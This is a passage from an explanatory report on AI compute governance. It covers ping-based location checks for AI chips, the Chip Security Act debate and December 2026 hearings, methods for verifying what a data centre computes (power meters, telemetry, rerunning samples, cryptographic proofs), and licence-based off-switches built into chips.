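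Real networks are slower than the ideal, so landmark servers must be close to the chips they check, which is expensive to arrange. *AI compute governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a checker that accepts only replies that arrive within 6 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum could travel at most 900 km each way in that time, so a prompt reply would prove that the chip was not across a border 900 km from the server. But the essay assumes that an ordinary connection takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times the ideal figure for fibre. An honest chip would then have to be within 100 km of a server to pass. According to the essay, covering every country that buys AI chips to that standard might be prohibitive, though not impossible.

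Export control can work with less precise location checks. IAPS distinguishes the general problem of finding a chip wherever it may be, which still needs research, from the narrower problem of showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. IAPS thinks the narrower problem is probably worth solving as soon as possible, with software alone, and illustrates the approach with real network delays from Japan and China. Country-level location is often enough for a customs investigator, who mainly wants to know which of several thousand customers to visit first.

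### What the timing cannot show

Ping-based checks are too coarse to tell one building from another. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects about 50 miles. A smuggler could therefore move chips from an approved data centre to an unapproved one across town without changing the result. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computers in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay at the location their owner declared.

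A chip that does not reply may be in China with its network connection cut, or it may be broken, in storage, or inside a secure site that its owner keeps off the internet for good reasons. A checker could require every unresponsive chip to be accounted for in some other way, but that means sending people to look at it.

Like remote attestation, the method fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. The results are promising, but a working system would have to distinguish between hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, after years of wear.

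IAPS expects moderately and highly advanced adversaries to find ways to manipulate the timing too. For greater precision, some systems assume that messages travel at the usual, congested speed of the internet, so an unusually direct private line can mislead them. Using the limit of 200 km per millisecond avoids this problem because it already allows for a perfect fibre, but it makes the circles larger. A link through the air could be faster still, so a very cautious checker would use 300 km per millisecond, which increases the 400 km in the first example to 600 km.

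The checks still have some use against ordinary smugglers, who would have to defeat them for thousands of chips and keep doing so. IAPS thinks that combining the checks with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups. The register matters because a measured location is useful only if the checker knows where the chip is supposed to be.

### CSET's assessment

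The most thorough assessment of the idea so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They conclude that location verification would help enforce export controls, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. They also say the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

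CSET tested each method for verifiability, accuracy, security (whether someone cheating could defeat it) and repeatability. Repeatability matters because a chip can leave the country after passing a check. The methods were physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips mailed in by their owners, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or ping. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

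Feldgoise and colleagues compared the two remaining methods, physical inspection and ping-based checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled what the methods would cost and how many diverted chips they could expect to detect. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Inspectors have to visit every site regularly, so their costs rise with the number of data centres. Once the landmarks and software for ping-based checks exist, checking another chip takes only a few more messages. CSET therefore expects the advantage of ping-based checks to grow as companies install more chips.

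A simulation can only vary the conditions its designers thought of, and smugglers may learn to defeat the pings more cheaply than in any of the scenarios. Still, a result that holds in all 10 million cases does not depend on one optimistic guess about prices or smuggling rates. CSET would still have inspectors follow up leads from the pings, since a person at the site can read serial numbers and see whether the chips are there.

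IAPS earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Action Fund's figures for 2024, 140,000 smuggled chips worth $5–7 billion, imply a price of about $36,000–50,000 per chip. The Russian deal fits this range, at $37,500 per chip. At $1 million, the system would therefore cost roughly as much as 20 to 28 smuggled chips. CSET's description of the cost as non-trivial suggests that $1 million is too low, but even a $100 million system would cost only as much as 2,000 to 2,800 chips, or at most 2% of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved in 2024.

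That comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. It leaves out the salaries of the people who follow up each alert, and an alert does not bring a chip back from China. Much of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, and Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the extra cost would deter "unknowable".

CSET also wants a single entity to know each chip's intended location and check it, however many times the chip is resold. If each exporter is responsible only for its own sales, no one may be responsible for the chips after the first buyer resells them. The single entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest and might lose a large buyer by reporting honestly.

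CSET recommends that regulators begin with a flexible rule. Companies would choose any method that met the four criteria, and BIS would monitor how the methods performed. After this trial period, BIS could require the best method or leave the choice open. A flexible start makes sense because nobody has much experience running such a system on a large scale, but it also gives smugglers time to look for the weakest method.

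### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a similar arrangement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, and to tell the government if they find credible evidence of it. In the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary has up to a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure such as regular audits at the customer's site, so exporters would not necessarily have to use pings.

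This flexibility has drawn criticism from people who want stronger checks. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill's audits are "periodic". An owner who can predict a visit can move or replace the evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, but the bill's deadline is a maximum and Commerce could act sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that governments could put in place in about a year, so the deadline is at least realistic for the simpler options.

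The chip industry has also criticised the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also argued that many data centres have no outside network connection, and that engineers should first validate the technology at the scale of a worldwide deployment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that audits and certificates from American companies would cover the disconnected sites. It calls the demand for worldwide validation a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide it. The Action Fund also says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips and that the necessary software could reach chips through an update. In response to the objection that the bill would put a kill switch or a backdoor into chips,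 it points out that the text rules out requiring a kill switch.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his November interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nobody else has confirmed this account from a supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

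The two sides are partly answering different questions. Engineers can almost certainly make a chip sign a number and measure how long it takes to reply. It is harder to predict whether the results would catch enough smugglers without giving BIS too many false alarms about honest customers with slow connections. A prototype on a few chips can't settle that, so the industry's word "untested" is fair here. But CSET's proposal to test several methods in a trial period answers that objection better than further delay would, because the trial would produce the missing evidence.

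In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool would verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

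Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A deployment that much larger than a laboratory test weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible. But Voltgrid News notes that the company has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it includes or what happens to a cloud provider that refuses. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100 and H200. The arrangement also differs from what CSET recommended. Nvidia supplies the tool, its customers run it, and the government sees the results when it conducts an audit. A buyer who means to resell chips to China would presumably avoid being a registered cloud provider.

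Some critics think that even ideal location checks would not show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and that its location would be the same in both cases. This is correct, so location checks have to be combined with rules about who may rent computers. The Commerce Department announced such a rule for remote access on 16 November. The article also says that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, but the bill requires a less ambitious system, since an occasional check of a chip's approximate region would be enough to generate leads.

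Supporters of the bill say it would help honest buyers. If the United States cannot tell where chips go, it must either refuse sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. With reliable checks, it could sell more freely to countries it trusts. IAPS makes the same argument. Freer sales would benefit a Malaysian or Indian company that wants chips for its own use. However, location checks would not oblige the government to relax its other restrictions, so such a company might be monitored without gaining easier access to chips.

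The bill's supporters also have not fully resolved a disagreement about privacy. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, so officials would have no live feed. CSET wants one central body to hold the intended location of every chip because companies lose track of chips after a resale. A more complete register would work better, but it would also reveal more about where every customer keeps its computers.

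### The December hearing and the defence bill

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling occurs. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

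Senators of both parties wanted tighter enforcement. According to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's department includes BIS, so senators can ask him why existing controls have let so many chips through.

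The Chip Security Act has moved faster than the investigation. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills that limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg expected Congress to approve the controls within days. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

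Putting the measure into the defence bill makes it likely to pass, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that this route inhibits debate about a new kind of export control. The objection has some force because the best independent study of the technology is less than three months old. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the one-year limit in the March version still applies, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to decide which checks exporters must use.

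## Checking what a data centre is computing

Location checks cannot show whether a chip is running a finished model or training a new one, and many proposed rules depend on that difference. An inspector could find out by reading everything on the machines, but few operators would agree, because the machines hold model weights, training data and customers' private conversations. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confirm a few agreed facts about a declared data centre, for example that it has not trained a model above a compute threshold, while revealing as little else as possible to the inspector.

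*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions about a known site: whether the declared work happened as described, and whether the chips also did undeclared work. Finding undeclared sites is a different problem, which depends on inspectors' powers and intelligence gathering. The table lists the main methods, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can detect or prevent | What the inspector learns | Works with existing chips? | Stage in late 2026 |
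|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Missing, added or moved chips | Size and layout of the site | Yes | Usable now |
| Measuring power | Training at a site that declared only inference | When and how hard the chips work | Yes | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Limiting links between groups of chips | Large training runs spread over many groups | How the site is wired | Yes, with changes to the network | On paper |
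| Signed reports from chips | Undeclared software or amounts of work | Whatever the report contains | Partly | Some functions on sale, but not secure against states |
| Recording work and rerunning samples | False descriptions of particular pieces of work | Ideally, only pass or fail | Yes, with added devices | Rerunning tested; the secure equipment on paper |

### Counting and sealing the chips

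Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that states could begin such inspections immediately if they let the inspectors in. Seals on the server cabinets would show whether anyone had opened a cabinet between visits.

A count of a site's chips sets an upper limit on what the site can compute, but the limit is often too high to be reassuring. Even 5,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies it, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

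For example, a site with 10,000 H100 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million. The operator would have to account for slightly more than two thirds of those chip-hours to rule out such a run. Over a full year the share rises to 92%, because someone could spread the same hidden run over more days. The other methods mostly check the register's entries or limit what could have happened in the hours it does not cover.

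### Measuring electricity

Every arithmetic operation uses energy, and an inspector can clamp a meter to a supply cable without touching the chips or their software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could rule out. This is difficult because some operations use far more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100 chip, they measured a low of 0.79 picojoules per operation on 8-bit whole numbers and a high of 19.5 picojoules on 32-bit decimals. An operator can do its declared work in a way that uses unusually little energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

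In their worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity, leaving 58% of the time free. Hidden work in the 8-bit format runs twice as fast as declared work in the usual 16-bit format, so the free time allows 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times as many operations as the machine could do at full capacity in the declared format. The meter would show nothing abnormal. The 1.16 figure assumes that several conditions favour the cheater at once, which may not be possible in practice, but a schedule they built to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

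The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and the operator accepts the tightest restrictions considered. That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a large site's computing is still a lot. If the A100 figure held for 10,000 H100 chips, the hidden share could reach 10^25 operations in about 200 days.

The pattern of current over time is more informative than the total. Each training step ends by updating the weights, which briefly changes how much current the chip draws, and inference has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, using 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They trained a classifier on labelled traces to tell training, inference and other work apart, and it was 97%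 accurate on models that were not among its examples.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without having seen examples of the disguise being tested. The hardest to catch mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier detected it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. A further rule, based on the dip in power at each update, raised detection to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about untried disguises. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

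A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an H200 while it did only what its operator had declared (idling and running inference) and flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless software change.

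The reference recording is this method's weak point. If it leaves out a kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly and the inspector knows something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can fail without any sign. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data completely hid the most inference-like training run. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works. The test also used only one chip and one small model, with 168 million weights, and the disguises were not tailored to evade the monitor.

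Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job at a site with thousands of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter at the point where electricity enters the site. In a large training run, all the chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference for many separate customers has no common rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

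In five-minute stretches of simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. This concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute stretches, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. Small training experiments suggest that an operator using this trick would need 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. It leaves out batteries large enough to remove the signal by smoothing the site's demand completely.

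### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Measuring how much data chips exchange can also help an inspector tell training from inference, without reading the contents. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data. In a simple arrangement, each chip works on different examples, and all of them then combine their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 300 billion weights, at two bytes each, one complete set of changes is 600 gigabytes, while a written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes.

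Scher and Thiergart would go further and limit the traffic physically. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a very slow one to everything else. If the outside link carried 100 megabits a second, it could transmit roughly three million tokens of text a second, but sending one complete set of changes would take more than 13 hours, and a large training run needs many thousands of them. A group of 128 H100 chips working alone would take about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

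To check limits on how much data groups of chips can exchange, an inspector needs to know how the site is wired and keep checking that nobody has added a cable, but doesn't need to see any code or data. Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to need only minor modifications to existing technology. The main threat to the limits is improved methods of distributed training, in which groups of chips exchange less data or exchange it less often. The limits also don't prevent work that fits inside one group, such as giving an existing model a small amount of extra training for a dangerous task.

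### Signed reports from the chips

Chips could also use remote attestation to sign reports on the computations they run. O'Gara and colleagues describe meters inside the chip that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity, providing a direct measurement for compute accounting. They also discuss confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. This could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as its size, without revealing the rest.

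Current Nvidia GPUs offer a form of confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it when one country tests another's model. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and its signed report would help to show that the model under test was the one in public use. However, they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues similarly think that functions inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but that insecure chips may first have to be replaced.

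Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an inspector could learn from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At a site where 10,000 chips were running only inference, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds, so an inspector would have to set a stricter threshold or wait for repeated alarms.

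Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the disguises exploited detailed knowledge of how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43–87% of them when it had not learned from examples of the same type. Detection rates were at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the biggest machines in the test had only eight GPUs.

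The readings come from software that the operator controls, so the operator could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that a working system would need signed readings, a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such protections do not yet exist. The method is already more useful for checking a company that rents computers in someone else's data centre, because the owner of the data centre can take the readings.

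*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could become harder to separate as developers rely more on long inference and on adapting finished models. A meter that reliably detects training would then miss a growing share of the work that matters.

### Rerunning a random sample

Power readings and counters may indicate that a chip is training, but they do not identify the model or the data. Records of the work can identify both, and an inspector can use hashes to check those records without taking them away. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Anyone who has the data can compute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and changing the data changes the hash.

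The operator divides its work into segments and gives the inspector a hash of each one, but keeps the data. The inspector later picks some segments at random, and the operator loads their data into a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. The inspector learns whether each selected segment passed.

A small sample can say a lot about a large record. If a share p of the segments is false and the inspector reruns n of them:

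chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the segments are false and the inspector reruns 300, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspector catches at least one about 95% of the time. For a given number of reruns, this chance depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. If only 0.1% are false, 300 reruns have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

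Whether a false share of 1% is tolerable depends on the size of the site. At a site with 10,000 H100 chips, 1% of the work is equivalent to the output of 100 chips, which would need nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. At a site with 200,000 chips, it is equivalent to the output of 2,000 chips, which could reach that total in about 145 days, so the largest sites need bigger samples.

The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose and hands over the hashes before finding out. It assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If half of the false segments passed anyway, the chance of catching one would drop from 95% to 78%. Finally, it assumes that correctly reported segments never fail. If 1% of them failed by accident, 95% of audits at a site with no false segments would produce at least one false alarm.

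The main limitation is that the sample covers only declared work. An operator who secretly trains a model and keeps no record of it could pass every rerun, because all the recorded segments would be genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore combine reruns with power meters. The reruns confirm that the declared work is accurate, and the meters help to show whether it accounts for everything the chips did. The drop in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's limit from 1.16 to 0.059 suggests how much combining the two methods helps.

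### Why a rerun gives different numbers

Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests they are processing together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word a language model picks, which may change every later word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a single prompt, run 1,000 times on the same model, produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word each time.

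Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by comparing the results statistically. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Most current software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the inspector start from the same seed, the number that determines the random sequence, they add identical random numbers and only the rounding differences remain. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. Where they differ, the method measures how far the total for the operator's token is below the total for the one the inspector would have picked. A narrow gap is probably due to rounding, while wide or frequent gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

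The inspector averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had switched to a cheaper copy of the model, with its weights stored at only four bits each. Checking the text is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the text already exists and the inspector's machine can process all of it in parallel. The method is weaker when the operator and inspector use different types of GPU. For one of the models, this made a small change in how randomly it chose its words hard to distinguish from honest variation.

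Other methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save compact fingerprints of these calculations that still match despite small numerical differences. Karvonen and colleagues developed a version that detects the four-bit copy from just two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text by other means, pass it through the model and obtain a perfect fingerprint.

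An inspector may also be able to reproduce the original numbers exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argues that most of the variation disappears if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided and the number of requests in each batch. The inspector can then repeat every addition in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model. One commenter on the draft objected that a whole data centre would have to freeze its software or constantly recheck it, but conceded that the burden was lighter than expected for inference. Training is harder to check because each step depends on the result of the one before.

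Cryptographers are working on an alternative to trusted machines called zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove that a particular computation produced a particular output without revealing the private data behind it. These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. zkLLM, for example, needs 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take 18 days. Cankaya assumes that one pass over the finished text is enough, and would prove only a random sample of requests. If 100 GPUs produced proofs for a fleet of 200,000, a day without a failed proof would then show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the requests were false.

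*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion weights by dividing the computation into chunks. The proofs cover a standardised version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. They do not show that the provider ran the original computation on its chips at the time it claims, so an inspector would still need records made during the computation.

### A design for states that do not trust each other's chips

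Rerunning needs a machine that both sides trust, and rival states may not be able to agree on one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that they would need confidence that nobody in the chip supply chain had planted a weakness, and that gaining it might take years of collaboration. Cankaya doubts that this is worth trying. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering its chemistry without adding any parts, and such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The draft architecture therefore lets each state rely on its own devices and has the devices check one another.

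*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that begins with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that passes, and only the hashes go to the inspector. The operator receives a copy of the taps' output through a glass fibre splitter, a part so simple that both sides can examine it under a microscope. The operator then recomputes the hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else. Further equipment removes any message hidden in the timing of the signals.

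When the inspector challenges some of the hashes, the operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, with no connection to other networks. The set contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the work and checks it against the agreed rules. A result leaves the set only if all the clusters agree, and it normally shows only that the sample passed. The weights and customers' data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

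Beyond the amount of computing, Cankaya wants the checks to establish whether a site runs only approved models, and whether anyone uses them for forbidden purposes such as developing weapons. The computer can compare a model with a list fairly mechanically, but judging a user's purpose would need AI inspectors, which make mistakes. Two commenters on the draft worried about the resulting false alarms. If these are common, a cheating state can keep the alarms it causes within the usual error rate and dismiss them as errors. Cankaya acknowledges the problem and wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, but has not yet designed one.

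The architecture also needs to cover every way information can enter or leave a group of chips. An operator might send information by radio or through the power lines. Large training runs may also cross the boundaries between groups, where recording all the traffic would be too expensive, so Cankaya suggests recording random portions of it. The plan starts with checking inference, and uses audits of finished models as a substitute for verifying training until inspectors can do that.

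Cankaya's target is for the checks to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $400 million in total, that means less than $40 million, and ideally less than $4 million. The target is a design requirement, not a cost estimate. Cankaya and colleagues do estimate that developing one demonstration device for the network link would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

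### How much remains to be built

The most optimistic broad assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split training over many small sites with little loss and that militaries will use AI for secret work. They still concluded that states, which cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, could do so after five years of serious work. They rated the detection of AI emergencies as "maybe" on the same schedule and expected only limited verification of AI in weapons. The scheme they outline for data centres combines special-purpose monitoring hardware at each site with a data centre that both sides have verified.

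Baker and colleagues published their report in the same month, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They say that readiness depends on research, rather than setting a date for it. They propose six layers of verification: security functions in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each full layer could in principle verify compliance alone. If three layers each missed a violation 20% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an operator who controls the building and employs the staff might defeat several layers at once.

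The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that progress came from the 2026 tests, mainly in recognising training on individual chips. Network taps are already an established product. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 commercial devices to record the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange. But nobody has built the tamper-resistant traffic filter that the low-trust design requires, and the sealed computers for rerunning work exist only as a plan that combines known parts.

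About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and non-profit organisations met in Berkeley to plan this work, at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a first version to build, in which the operator declares its work and the inspector checks it with added devices and a small, sealed verification cluster. Interest in small demonstrations grew because engineers can make them from ordinary components, but the field was short of people and money. The participants also found essentially no community in mainland China working on treaty verification. This is a practical obstacle because the design requires each side to build and test equipment that it trusts.

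## Building limits and off-switches into chips

Inspections can reveal a forbidden training run, but someone still has to stop it. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce the ban automatically, by not running without authorization or by limiting how much they compute and how many of them can work together. Nobody has yet built such a mechanism to the standard a government would need.

### How a chip licence works

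A chip licence is a signed permission, valid for a limited time or amount of work, without which a chip stops or slows. The issuer could be a national regulator, the chip's designer or a group of states. The most detailed published design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works in five steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to the issuer.
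2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The chip subtracts one from the allowance for each operation and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

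The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because the old licence will not match the chip's next nonce. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new licence to use it. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can carry the nonces and licences on a storage device. For this reason, the method is often called offline licensing in the literature.

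Because the chip counts operations rather than days, it does not need a tamper-proof clock. But an idle chip uses none of its allowance, so a licence meant to last 30 days at full use lasts 60 if the chip runs half the time.

A chip could slow down rather than stop when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, and compares it with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features under licence. The limit would reduce 10,000 chips to the computing power of 100, though a million unlicensed chips would still match 10,000 licensed ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might want similar controls for business reasons, because some customers breach Nvidia's terms by linking its cheaper gaming chips together for AI training.

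### Stopping by default

A remote command to stop a chip has to reach it. An owner who wants to keep working can block the command by unplugging the network cable or shielding the room, and the sender may not know where the chip is. A chip that needs a licence stops if no messages arrive, so blocking them doesn't help the owner. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, like the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move.

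The disadvantage is delay. Suppose that licences last 30 days at full use and expire evenly over the month. If the issuer stops renewing them:

share of chips stopped = days since the last renewal ÷ length of the licence

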